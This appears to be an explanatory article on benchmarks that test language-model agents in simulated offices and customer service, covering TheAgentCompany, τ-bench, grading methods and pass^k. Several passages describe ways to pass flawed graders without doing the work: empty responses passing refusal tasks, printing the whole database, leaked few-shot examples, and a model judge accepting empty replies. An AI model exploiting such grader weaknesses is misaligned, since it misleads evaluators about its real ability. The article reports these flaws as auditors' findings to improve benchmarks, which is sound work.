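# Benchmarks for language-model agents in simulated workplaces: communication, interactivity, tool use and hosting

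## What a simulated workplace contains and how the benchmarks are compared

A workplace benchmark for language-model agents is a set of office or customer-service tasks, together with a simulation of the software, records and people they involve. Researchers give an AI system one task at a time, let it work without help, and check the results. Several of the best-known workplace benchmarks appeared in 2024, including τ-bench, WorkArena, CRMArena, OSWorld and TheAgentCompany. Developers use the scores to compare models. Employers and economists are interested in them because a score on realistic office work looks like evidence about which jobs software can do.

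How good a benchmark's evidence is depends on what its simulated workplace contains, so the same score means different things on different benchmarks. τ-bench has the agent handle customer service for a shop or an airline. OSWorld gives it a desktop computer with office programs and nobody to talk to. TheAgentCompany gives it a job at a software firm, with a chat server and seventeen simulated co-workers.

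### One task from instruction to score

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a short project-management task that has most of the parts any such benchmark needs. The AI system must open Plane, a website on which the firm tracks its work, and go to the Analytics page. There it must collect six figures, such as the number of open tasks and the number of unassigned issues, then write a summary and post it in a particular channel of the company chat.

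An *agent* is a language model that acts in steps, calling tools or operating software until it ends the task. A language model by itself only takes in text (and often images) and puts out text, so a program called a *harness* carries out actions for it, such as opening a web page. Xu and colleagues ran most of their tests with OpenHands, an open-source harness that gives a model a command line, a Python session and a web browser. At each step, OpenHands sends the model the history of the task so far and the latest observation, usually a text outline of the current browser page. The model replies with its next action, OpenHands carries it out, and the result becomes the next observation.

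Such an action is a *tool call*, a structured request from the agent to a function. To open the Analytics page, the agent sends the browser function a click command and the label of the element to click. It then makes a few more calls to type the summary and post it. Customer-service benchmarks often have more specific functions, so a single call might cancel an order. The harness also limits how long an agent can run, so that one making no progress eventually stops. In Inspect Evals' *The Agent Company*, a partial 2026 reimplementation of the benchmark, the limit is 100 messages, as in the original.

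The *environment* is what the agent acts on: Plane and the issues in it, the chat server, the files, and any simulated people. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. Here, the state s is everything in the company's systems at a given moment. An action a leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent then receives an observation o that reveals only part of that state. It has to choose its next action from what it has seen and done so far. In an office, much of the difficulty comes from this partial view. The agent sees one web page at a time, and the figure it needs may be in a file it has not opened, or only a colleague may have it.

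A *grader* turns the finished attempt into a score. For the summary task, the grader checks three *checkpoints*, intermediate milestones that earn points before the task is complete. Opening the Analytics page earns 1 point, collecting all the figures earns 3, and sharing the summary in the right channel earns 1. An agent that does everything else correctly but posts in the wrong channel gets 4 points out of 5 and has not completed the task. Xu and colleagues report both the share of tasks an agent completes in full and a score with partial credit.

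*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, distinguishes two things a grader can check. The *transcript* is the full record of an attempt, including every message and tool call. The *outcome* is the state of the environment at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. The summary task requires checking both. The message in the chat channel is part of the outcome, but opening the Analytics page changes nothing in the firm's records, so a grader has to look for it in the transcript. Most graders in TheAgentCompany are short handwritten programs, and some contain mistakes. The maintainers of Inspect Evals found problems in many of the graders they ported, such as failing a correct answer over a small formatting difference.

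A score also measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out. Xu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in OpenHands, where it completed 8.6% of the tasks. In their tests, OWL RolePlay, a harness that divides the work among several agents, completed 4.0% with GPT-4o and a second OpenAI model. Both harnesses lost points to failures that had little to do with office skill. OpenHands, which read pages as text, repeatedly failed to click the "x" on a welcome pop-up on the firm's file-sharing site. OWL worked from the visual page and had less trouble with the pop-up, but it clicked on wrong elements more often.

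### Colleagues and customers

In an office benchmark, the agent plays an employee. It gets full instructions at the start from someone who takes no further part in the task. Xu and colleagues wrote their tasks so that a human worker could generally finish without asking that person anything more, though the worker might need to ask a co-worker. In one finance task, the agent fills in a section of the US tax form for research credits, using two spreadsheets and an instruction booklet. Correct answers to the section's 16 questions earn 5 points. Another 3 points depend on whether the agent contacted the right finance director, David Wong, about two questions that the documents leave ambiguous. David Wong is a *simulated colleague*, meaning a language model or script that plays a co-worker whom the agent can message.

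A service agent starts out knowing less. When a customer writes in, the agent has to find out through conversation what the customer wants. A second language model plays the *simulated customer*, following instructions about who the customer is and what has gone wrong. The agent must also follow a *policy document*, which contains the company's written rules, such as who may have a refund.

Anthropic outlines a test of this sort in which a frustrated customer is owed a refund. The agent must verify the customer's identity, issue a refund of no more than 100, and send a confirmation, all within ten turns of conversation. One grader checks the records for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another, a language model, judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

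Colleagues and customers play different roles in simulated workplaces, though dealing with either is often called "interaction". A colleague usually holds one missing piece of the answer, while a customer holds the whole request, may reveal it gradually, and may ask for something the policy forbids, which the agent should refuse. Tone matters in customer service because the conversation is part of the product. In the office, the agent talks to a colleague mainly to get a form or a record right. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, and a benchmark built on only one setting would not reveal this.

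### An invented software company

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark set in an imaginary start-up of the same name, which sells databases, search software and AI tools. Xu and colleagues modelled the firm's products on real open-source projects, such as the graph database JanusGraph and the streaming database RisingWave, and filled its internal sites partly with data from real software projects. A staff list gives the ages, roles and chat channels of seventeen people, from the chief technology officer, Sarah Johnson, to a frontend engineer, Jessica Chen. The agent is also on the list, with "All" entered for its role, responsibilities, project and channels.

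The agent works on a sandboxed machine, the counterpart of an office laptop, with a browser, a code editor and a Linux terminal. From there it can reach four internal websites:

- GitLab holds the firm's code and its technical wiki pages.
- ownCloud stores and shares documents, much as Google Drive does.
- Plane tracks issues and "sprints", the short work cycles of software teams.
- RocketChat carries the staff's messages, in the manner of Slack.

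All four are open-source programs that a tester can run and reset to the same starting data. Of the benchmark's 175 tasks, 79 need RocketChat, 71 need GitLab, 70 need ownCloud and 17 need Plane. These counts total 237, so many tasks need more than one program.

In one longer task, the agent must manage a sprint for the RisingWave project. It must move unfinished issues to the next cycle in Plane, notify the people responsible on RocketChat, fetch the code from GitLab, and run a script that measures how much of the code the tests cover. It must then upload a report to ownCloud and revise it after comments from a simulated project manager. In the example Xu and colleagues give, the agent moves the issues, sends the messages and fetches the code, but fails to run the script and gets no further.

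Xu and colleagues used labour statistics to choose a software company as their simulated workplace. They estimated the total value of each occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, by multiplying the number of people in it by their median salary. Software developers, financial managers, general managers and registered nurses all ranked high. They dropped nursing because it takes physical work, and chose a software company because it could include tasks from the other categories. They chose the individual tasks less systematically, drawing on O*NET's task lists, co-authors' own experience of the jobs, and brainstorming with language models. Twenty people then spent about 3,000 hours building the tasks.

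The tasks lean towards programming. Software engineering accounts for 69, human resources for 29, project management for 28, administration for 15, data science for 14 and finance for 12, with 8 left over. In the paper's September 2025 revision, the best performer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of all tasks, including 38% of the software tasks but only one of the twelve in finance. The overall score therefore depends on the mix of tasks, and a firm with more accountants than programmers would want to weight the categories differently. These results are for models from 2024 and early 2025 and are weak evidence about newer ones.

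Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they preferred tasks with clear goals that a program could grade, which leaves out design work and new product ideas. People tried every task to check that it was feasible, but the researchers collected no data on how well human professionals perform, so the 30% figure can't be compared with human performance. They also warn readers not to conclude from the benchmark alone that a particular job may be fully automated.

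### The five criteria

Xu and colleagues built the benchmark around five properties they thought a test of workplace agents should have, then checked 18 other benchmarks for the same properties.

The first property is varied real work, meaning tasks that people in several occupations do for a living. Xu and colleagues fault SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems from GitHub, because its work is real but its range is narrow. The second property is interaction, because an agent in an office has to communicate with the people there. The third is long tasks with checkpoints, so that the score can show how far an agent got through a job of many steps. The fourth is a versatile *interface*, which lets the agent act through several kinds of channel, including the web, ordinary programs, a terminal and chat. The last is a *self-hosted environment*, which testers can run and reset on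 their own machines. Xu and colleagues object to *hosted platforms*, which run on a vendor's servers, because they want comparisons between agents to stay constant over time.

Four of the benchmarks in Xu and colleagues' table matter most for workplace agents. τ-bench covers retail and airline customer service. In WorkArena, agents use a browser to operate ServiceNow, a commercial platform for running company processes. CRMArena uses Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records, and its tasks are those of service agents, analysts and managers. OSWorld covers office programs and coding on a full desktop computer. The table below shows how Xu and colleagues marked these four, with their own benchmark in the last row. It omits their interfaces column, which lists the available channels instead of a yes or no.

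| Benchmark | Varied real work | Interaction | Long tasks with checkpoints | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | yes | yes | no | no |
| WorkArena | yes | no | no | no |
| CRMArena | yes | no | no | no |
| OSWorld | yes | no | no | yes |
| TheAgentCompany | yes | yes | yes | yes |

TheAgentCompany is the only entry in the full table with a "yes" in all four of these columns, and the only one with a "yes" for checkpoints. This is expected, because Xu and colleagues used their own design goals for the benchmark as the columns. τ-bench would have looked better if the columns had included whether an agent succeeds every time it repeats a task, or whether it obeys written rules. The table also reflects the field in 2024, the date of its newest benchmarks. Xu and colleagues wrote at that time that most other benchmarks did not measure communication, and that τ-bench did so only for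 customer service. Smallville and Sotopia also have a "yes" for interaction, but they simulate social life and contain no office work.

The marks are less precise than they look. The interaction column is headed "Requires Interaction", but according to the caption, a "yes" means only that the agent *can* interact with simulated characters while it works. τ-bench and TheAgentCompany both get a "yes", although every task in τ-bench is a conversation with a customer and fewer than half of the tasks in TheAgentCompany need the chat server.

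The checkpoint column has a similar problem because it combines two properties. Its heading mentions long tasks, but the caption's test is whether graders award partial scores at intermediate points. A benchmark with day-long tasks would get a "no" if graders scored only the final result, and the five-point summary task fits the definition even though it is short.

A "no" can also mean different things. Mind2Web, an earlier set of browsing tasks, fails the self-hosting criterion because it has no running environment, while WorkArena and CRMArena fail it because they depend on a vendor's platform. The comparison gives no reason for τ-bench's "no", which is open to dispute.

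## How a benchmark decides that a task succeeded

The checkpoint column shows only one of the choices that determine a score. A benchmark's designers decide whether the grader inspects the final records, the steps the agent took to produce them, or both, and whether a partly finished task earns credit. They also decide how many times the agent attempts each task and whether it must succeed every time. τ-bench inspects the final records, gives no partial credit, and reports how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts. TheAgentCompany inspects both records and steps, and reports one score with partial credit and one without.

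### Comparing the records at the end

*Final-state grading* compares the records left at the end of a task with the correct ones, regardless of the steps the agent took. In τ-bench, every task has a reference list of actions, such as cancelling one reservation and booking another. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes how the grader uses this list after the conversation ends. The grader resets the database to its starting data, carries out the reference actions, and compares the result with the database the agent left. If the two differ, the task scores zero. For some tasks, the grader also searches the agent's messages for text that the customer needed to receive.

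The rule fits service work well, since a customer who wanted a different flight mostly cares whether the right flight is now booked. An agent can look things up in any order, or correct its own mistake, without lowering its score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also describes the criterion as deterministic, meaning that the same final records always get the same score. Sierra, which develops τ-bench, designed the tasks in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, to suit this kind of grading. According to Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real-world scenarios*, the tasks are built from small actions, such as switching on mobile data, that each leave a change a program can check.

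Politeness does not affect the result under final-state grading. When Sierra announced *𝜏³-Bench*, a further extension released in March 2026, it said that success in the new banking tasks depends on the database updates and not on how convincing the conversation sounds. A curt agent passes if it opens the right dispute, and any agent that freezes the wrong card fails, however charming it is. The conversation can still cause a failure if the agent misunderstands the request or the required piece of text never appears. But a false statement to the customer does not change the result as long as the records are correct.

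*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Amazon, separated the steps that change the environment from those that only read it, then looked for where failed attempts went wrong. In τ-bench, each additional deviation in a step that changed the environment cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. Deviations in read-only steps had little or no effect. Agents probably do most of their real damage when they write to a database, but the grader would produce some of this pattern by itself, because it compares database records and a wasted or careless lookup doesn't change them.

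A final-state grader can also miss errors in records it doesn't compare. If it checks only the ticket the agent was supposed to update, it will miss the deletion of a different one. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of 224 scheduling, messaging, file and project-management tasks, computes the difference over the full environment, so its graders can fail an agent for changing something unrelated. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend the same check in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They also recommend that the answer key include every acceptable end state. If a customer would be happy with either of two flights but the key lists only one, an agent that books the other is wrongly marked as having failed.

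### Points for partial work

An agent can earn points at checkpoints before it completes a task. Xu and colleagues assigned these points by each checkpoint's importance to the task, and a person who had not written the task then checked that the weights were consistent. Difficulty also affects the points. In one programming task, the agent downloads the code of the JanusGraph database, builds it and starts it as a server. Building it earns 3 of the 6 points because the build works only if the agent first changes a configuration file.

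TheAgentCompany's score with partial credit combines the points with a bonus for finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

Here F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In the sprint-management task, the agent never got the code-coverage script to run, and it scored as follows.

| Checkpoint | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 | 2 |
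| Notify the people responsible | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch the code and measure test coverage | 1 | 2 |
| Share the report on ownCloud | 0 | 2 |
| Revise it after the manager's comments | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

The agent earned 4 of the 8 points and did not finish the task, so its score is 0.5 × 4/8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. With 7 points it would have scored about 0.44, and with all 8 it would have scored 1. Xu and colleagues chose this jump to reward finishing. It makes sense for a report that nobody can use until it is complete, but less sense when the task is to send a list of messages and the agent sends most of them.

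F on its own is *all-or-nothing completion*. It is the easiest score to interpret if the question is whether an employer could hand over the whole task, but an agent that did nothing and an agent that made one mistake at the end both score zero. It also becomes harsher as tasks get longer. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time. This is a serious problem for a benchmark such as ORGWorld, which has to decide when a whole workday counts as solved.

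In TheAgentCompany, an agent can earn points for messaging colleagues, such as the 3 points for consulting the finance director. But the formula has no deductions, so an agent that messages six people before finding the right one loses no points unless a checkpoint covers it.

The graders for 51 of the 175 tasks use a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the sprint task, it judges whether the report is clear and complete and takes account of the manager's comments. Xu and colleagues argue that worries about this should be dismissed because the model mostly does simple extraction and classification, a keyword search runs first, and three to five contributors reviewed and tested the graders. They cite earlier research on the precision of model judges but don't report how often this one agrees with people. Zhu and colleagues ask for that evidence, and point out that in WebArena, a set of website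 tasks, a model judge accepted an empty reply as correct on tasks whose answer was "N/A".

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of tasks, the best result in the September 2025 revision, and scored 39.3% with partial credit. These two figures and the formula imply that it earned about 48% of the available points per task on average, and about 26% on the tasks it failed to finish. So most of its failures were far from complete. The eight entries for models run through a company's API rank in the same order on both measures.

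AIMS, a Stanford database of test results, lists the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench as saturated in its *tau2-bench* entry, which usually means that the best agents score too high to be distinguished. Sierra's customer-service tasks in banking were much harder when they came out. The best model then, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of them, and on 40% when Sierra gave it the exact documents it needed.

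### Succeeding every time

A customer-service agent handles the same kind of request thousands of times, so an average success rate leaves out something a company would want to know. τ-bench therefore reports *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate attempts at the same task. If an agent makes n attempts and succeeds in c of them, the estimate for that task is

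pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded, and the benchmark's overall figure is the average over its tasks.

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts has an ordinary success rate, or pass^1, of 0.75. Of the 70 ways to choose four of those attempts, 15 contain only successes, so its pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power gives 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. The 0.75 is itself an estimate from only eight attempts, and an estimate that is too high raises the result more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

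Programming benchmarks often report the similarly written pass@k, which is the probability of *at least one* success in k attempts. Any four of these eight attempts include a success, so the agent's pass@4 is 1. This metric is useful when a programmer can test several candidate solutions and keep the one that works. It is less suitable for customer service, where the agent gets one attempt and a wrong refund goes out before anyone can choose a better result.

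Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k. Suppose one agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both have a pass^1 of 0.50, but the first has a pass^4 of 0.50 and the second about 0.06. A company could use the first agent for the half of the work it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did.

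The early airline results in Sierra's guide to its *τ-bench* code fall somewhere between these two cases. GPT-4o with ordinary tool calls had a pass^1 of 0.42 and a pass^4 of 0.20. If it had had the same 42% chance on every task, its pass^4 would have been about 0.03, so it must have handled some tasks dependably and others hardly ever. The ranking of agents can also change between pass^1 and pass^4. GPT-4o had a higher pass^1 when it produced only actions (0.365) than when it wrote out its reasoning before each action (0.325), but a lower pass^4 (0.140 against 0.160). The pass^4 gap amounts to one of the 50 airline tasks and could easily be chance. Sierra also found that some models with lower scores on its banking tasks were much more consistent across repeated trials.

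Consistency is of little use, however, if an agent usually fails. Princeton researchers publish a separate consistency score for agents on airline tasks. On their page for *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an agent with 32.1% accuracy gets 0.69 for consistent outcomes, while one with 78.5% accuracy gets 0.50. The first agent presumably scores higher because of tasks it fails every time. pass^k avoids this problem because an agent that always fails scores zero.

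Some leaderboards instead report an agent's best run. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) tests many agents on many benchmarks, and the tables in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) give the accuracy of the best run for each combination of model and harness. The best of several runs will tend to score above the average, and more runs will tend to raise the best score.

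### Faults in τ-bench, and what was repaired

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns only empty responses therefore passes these tasks. They made up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, so the empty-response agent scored higher on the airline tasks than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks were graded by checking for text copied from the database, so an agent could pass them by printing the entire database.

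The grader correctly treats these customers' requests as ones to refuse, but it doesn't distinguish a reasoned refusal from silence. Publishing the do-nothing agent's score beside the others would show this problem with almost no extra work, and Zhu and colleagues' checklist includes baselines.

Other faults were in the answer keys. Princeton's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known problems. Some keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the company's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that the rules said it could not cancel, so an agent that followed the policy would fail. A few tasks asked for changes to flights on dates already past. The Princeton researchers removed all 24 tasks and recalculated their results on the remaining 26, which raised the highest accuracy from 58.8% to 83.1%. WorkBench,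 an office benchmark, also needed a corrected answer key.

HAL tested a *few-shot* agent, which gets worked examples in its instructions, but the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. HAL announced on its TAU-bench Airline page that it had removed the agent's results on 8 December 2025. In the archived attempts that Liu examined, GPT-4.1 passed 51% of tasks as the few-shot agent and 29% in Tool-Calling, a harness written for τ-bench. DeepSeek V3 passed 22% as the few-shot agent and 38% in Tool-Calling. The two harnesses differ in other ways too, so it is hard to tell from these results how much the leaked examples helped.

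Liu's audit, published in November 2026, found a less obvious fault on the same leaderboard. HAL counted ungraded attempts as failures. HAL's general-purpose agent, the Generalist, trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points on the 41 airline tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database. τ-bench grades an attempt only when the conversation formally ends, and the Generalist often sent a closing message and quit without triggering that ending. Only 51% of its attempts reached the grader, compared with 98% for Tool-Calling, so the 13-point gap is not clear evidence that a general agent does worse on specialised work.

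When Liu graded the missing attempts under τ-bench's own rule, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, and the overall comparison became a tie. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the reference solution only reads the database. An attempt at these tasks passes if it changes nothing, the weakness Zhu and colleagues had found. On tasks that required a change to the database, the Generalist's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%. This smaller gain is better evidence of ability, because Liu found the required change among the agent's own actions in all 23 attempts that newly passed.

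HAL's maintainers reproduced Liu's findings and added warnings dated 5 October 2026. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound, but the scores have not changed.

Sierra made more than 75 fixes to tasks when it released τ³-bench, according to EvalScope's *tau3 bench* guide. Sierra credits many of the revisions to outside audits, especially Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and to contributors including Anthropic. It says the changes correct wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the grading criteria, but it does not mention the empty-response problem in its announcement.

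Better tasks also make old scores harder to use. The new code substantively changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu regraded 800 recorded attempts by four older models under the new criteria, and 77 changed from pass to fail or the reverse. Individual models' scores fell by as much as 7 points or rose by as much as 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

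A later correction to the code that grades the banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Sierra announced this one and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. A third case was a bug in the re-grading program, which misread four telecom files and rebuilt the environment without tools that the recorded attempts had used. The program kept running, and the scores fell by 59 to 82 points. A volunteer wrote a fix, but Sierra had not adopted it as of 3 November 2026. Sierra has since moved results from version 2.0 of the benchmark to a separate tab of its leaderboard, which at least stops readers from accidentally comparing them with results from other versions.

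### Percentages from different benchmarks

Scores of 30% on TheAgentCompany and 56% on an airline leaderboard can't establish that office work is harder for agents than customer service, although that may be true.

A partial-credit score alone can't be converted into an all-or-nothing score, because very different performances can earn the same partial credit. On TheAgentCompany's partial-credit scale, one agent could score 25% by completing a quarter of the tasks and earning nothing on the others, while another could score 25% by earning half the points on every task and completing none. An all-or-nothing benchmark would give the first agent 25% and the second zero.

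The scales also start and end at different points. After HAL removed the few-shot agent from its airline page, the highest score there was 56%, or 28 of 50 tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing would pass 19 of those tasks. It would earn no points on the example checkpoints that Xu and colleagues give, because each one requires the agent to do something. An airline agent that followed every rule would still score below 100%, because some of the answer keys are faulty.

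Comparisons within a single benchmark are safer, provided the agents had the same task version, grader and number of attempts. Even then, small differences may be due to chance. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 once on each τ²-bench airline task and got 58.0%, while the official leaderboard, with four attempts per task, lists 62.5%. The standard error of the Inspect Evals figure is 7.1 percentage points, so chance could explain the 4.5-point gap. The Inspect Evals result is also compatible with many different rankings of GPT-5 against its nearest rivals.

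## Interaction with a simulated customer

Researchers call very different tests "interactive". An agent in WorkArena interacts with a web page that changes when clicked. An agent in τ-bench also interacts with a simulated customer, who reveals an order number, wishes and changes of mind only as the conversation goes on. It therefore helps to split interactivity into separate properties.

### Three properties of an interactive test

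A customer-service task can be interactive in any of the following ways, and it can have one of these properties without the others.

- *Hidden information*: another party replies to the agent and knows things that the agent needs and cannot look up.
- *Shared control*: the other party can also change the system that the agent is working on.
- *Independent change*: the environment changes even if the agent does nothing.

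A task has hidden information if the agent has to ask the customer for something it needs to know. For example, a customer exchanging a keyboard may accept one without a backlight if the backlit ones are out of stock, but the shop's records don't include that preference. A task can involve a long conversation without having hidden information. If the customer's first message contains the order number and every preference, the agent could ignore the later replies and still make the correct exchange.

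Shared control matters when a customer's phone has no signal because it is in airplane mode. The company's agent can't operate the phone, so the customer has to change the setting and may press the wrong button.

In τ-bench, only the agent's own function calls change the database. If the agent waited an hour in the middle of a task, the stock would stay the same, whereas in a real shop someone else might buy the last keyboard. Gaia2, a benchmark from 2025, centres on independent change, and new messages can arrive while its agent is working. However, that agent is a personal assistant, not an office or service-desk worker.

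Sierra's original τ-bench tasks of 2024 have hidden information, its telecom tasks of 2025 add shared control, and its banking and voice tasks of 2026 have limited forms of independent change.

### One retail conversation

In τ-bench, the model playing the customer follows a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one instruction from the retail set, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who has just received an order and wants to exchange his mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and his thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting, he will take one with no backlight. He is "detail-oriented" and wants to deal with everything in one go.

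The agent has 15 functions and the shop's policy document. The shop's database holds records of 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and neither the agent nor the customer can see it directly. Seven of the functions change these records, for example by cancelling an order. The others look things up, do arithmetic or pass the customer to a human.

Under the policy, the agent must first identify the customer by email address, or by name and postcode. Before it changes any record, it must describe the change and get an explicit yes. It can exchange items from an order only once, so it must get the full list of items before it acts. The software enforces some rules itself. For example, it rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Sierra left other rules for the agent to apply, including the airline's baggage allowances.

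On each turn, the agent either calls one function or sends one message. Only the agent sees the result of a function call. After a message, the customer model reads its instruction and the conversation so far, then writes a reply. In the 2024 tests, the agent could take at most 30 actions. When the customer model writes a stop signal, the episode ends and grading begins.

GPT-4o's attempt at the Rossi task began well. Rossi said he wanted to make a couple of exchanges, declined to give his email address, and offered his name and postcode, which the agent accepted. When the agent asked what he wanted to exchange, he started with the keyboard. The agent found no full-size clicky model with coloured lighting in stock and offered two alternatives. Rossi chose the one without a backlight and confirmed the exchange, and the agent carried it out.

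The customer mentioned the thermostat only after the agent had exchanged the first item. The agent found a suitable thermostat, got his confirmation and called the exchange function again. The call returned an error because the first exchange had changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The agent passed the case to a human, and the task scored zero. In the correct solution, the agent makes a single exchange containing both items.

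Each step looked reasonable, and the agent chose the right keyboard, but it didn't ask Rossi for a full list of items first. Rossi had mentioned more than one exchange, and the policy required the agent to remind customers to list everything. Sierra acknowledges that the simulated customer approved the first exchange without knowing the rule, but argues that real customers don't know company policies either. That seems fair in this case, since only the agent had the policy.

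The agent also failed partly by chance, since it might have passed if the customer model had named both items in one message. Sierra deliberately lets the customer's wording vary between attempts, which is one reason it reports pass^k as well as an average.

The outcome, on the other hand, must not vary. Rossi's instruction includes a fallback preference because otherwise he might choose the white backlight in one attempt and no backlight in the next, and the grader would have no single correct database to compare with. To find such ambiguities, Sierra ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the tasks that rarely or never succeeded. Fixing the outcome makes grading dependable, but it means that a simulated customer's wishes, including any change of mind, are scripted before the conversation starts.

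### Where the first agents failed

GPT-4o was the best model in Sierra's 2024 tests, completing 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks. Sierra examined one GPT-4o attempt at each retail task and traced 36 failures to the agent. In about 55% of them, the agent put a wrong detail into a function call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. Another 25% were wrong decisions like the one in the Rossi case. In 19%, the agent handled only part of a longer request.

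Many of these failures had little to do with conversation. One customer clearly explained that she wanted a less bright desk lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, but the agent picked the wrong lamp from the shop's list. In other tasks, the customer needs information from the agent. Mei Davis, for example, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she will choose whichever saves more money, so the agent has to work out both amounts and tell her.

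Sierra also removed the policy document to test how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's retail score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so common sense was enough for most of the retail tasks it could do. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline tasks were therefore a much better test of whether GPT-4o could follow company rules, although some had faulty answer keys. GPT-3.5 scored about 10% on the airline tasks with or without the policy, which suggests that it could barely use the rules.

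Newer models do much better. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 81% in retail and 83% in airline when tested in text. The airline score is well above the 62.5% on the official τ²-bench leaderboard. Corrected tasks could explain some of the difference, and so could a newer version of the model. The paper reports an 85% average across three domains for GPT-5, but Sierra's later post about the same research, *τ-voice*, attributes that average to GPT-5.2 and two rival models.

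These scores do not measure how much harder the conversation makes a task. Measuring that would require also testing the agent on the same task without a customer.

### Guiding a customer who has to act

Sierra made this comparison with the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. The agent has 13 functions for the phone company's records, and the simulated customer has 30 functions for a simulated phone. If a customer abroad has no mobile data, the agent can enable roaming on the account, but only the customer can read the phone's status bar or switch mobile data on. The agent has to ask the customer to check the right thing, interpret the answer and explain what to do next.

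A program builds the tasks by combining small faults, such as airplane mode being on. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that fix it, and a check that the fix worked. The program produced 2,285 tasks, from which Sierra selected 114 with two to nine faults each.

A capable customer model that can call functions might repair the phone without the agent's help. Sierra therefore restricted the customer to acting on the agent's requests, and the functions return only what a person could read on the screen.

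In the normal version, the agent guides this customer. In the version without a customer, the agent controls the phone itself and receives a ticket that describes the problem and what counts as a solution. The scores below for agents working alone are calculated from the normal scores and the drops that Sierra reports.

| Model | Guiding a customer | Working alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
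| GPT-4.1 | 34% | about 52% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | 42% | about 67% | 25 points |

This is good evidence that dealing with the customer made the tasks harder for these two models. They had other difficulties too, since both failed many tasks even when they controlled everything. In the normal version, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Long tasks were also hard without a customer, and the gap between the versions shrank as tasks got longer.

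The comparison can't separate the effects of hidden information and shared control, because removing the customer removes both. The agent gets a ticket describing the problem, which it would otherwise have to find out, and it no longer has to talk anyone through the repair. A version in which the agent questions the customer but operates the phone itself would separate the two effects. The simulated customers also made mistakes, which were serious enough to block success in 3 of the 50 telecom conversations that Sierra checked, so they may account for a few points of the difference.

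In another version, the agent was given the full list of steps for solving the problem and had to work through them with the customer. Both models scored higher, with a larger gain for o4-mini, so much of the difficulty in the normal version came from working out what to do while also handling a conversation.

Sierra also varied the customers' personalities. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with her phone, and another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered by technical terms. Agents tended to do better with the administrator, but customers with no described personality were at least as hard to help as the librarian.

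The 2025 gap no longer describes the best agents, which can now guide this simulated customer through nearly all the faults in this set. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, a leaderboard based on the company's own tests, lists two models at 99.1%, or one failure in 114 tasks. Working alone could raise their scores by less than one percentage point.

It is less clear how far that extends to real technical support. The program that generates the tasks is public, so developers could train a model on thousands of similar ones, and no one can tell from the scores alone whether any did. Sierra also notes that the benchmark does not explicitly model the gap between an expert and a novice. Bridging that gap is a large part of the work when a real customer doesn't know what "roaming" means.

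Agents still often fail with other simulated customers. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on booking flights, hotels, kayaks and other services, often several in one conversation. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, succeeded in all three attempts on 41% of tasks. A model judge still gave its conversations an average of 4.95 out of 5 for helpfulness, so a conversation that seemed helpful was poor evidence that the agent had done the job.

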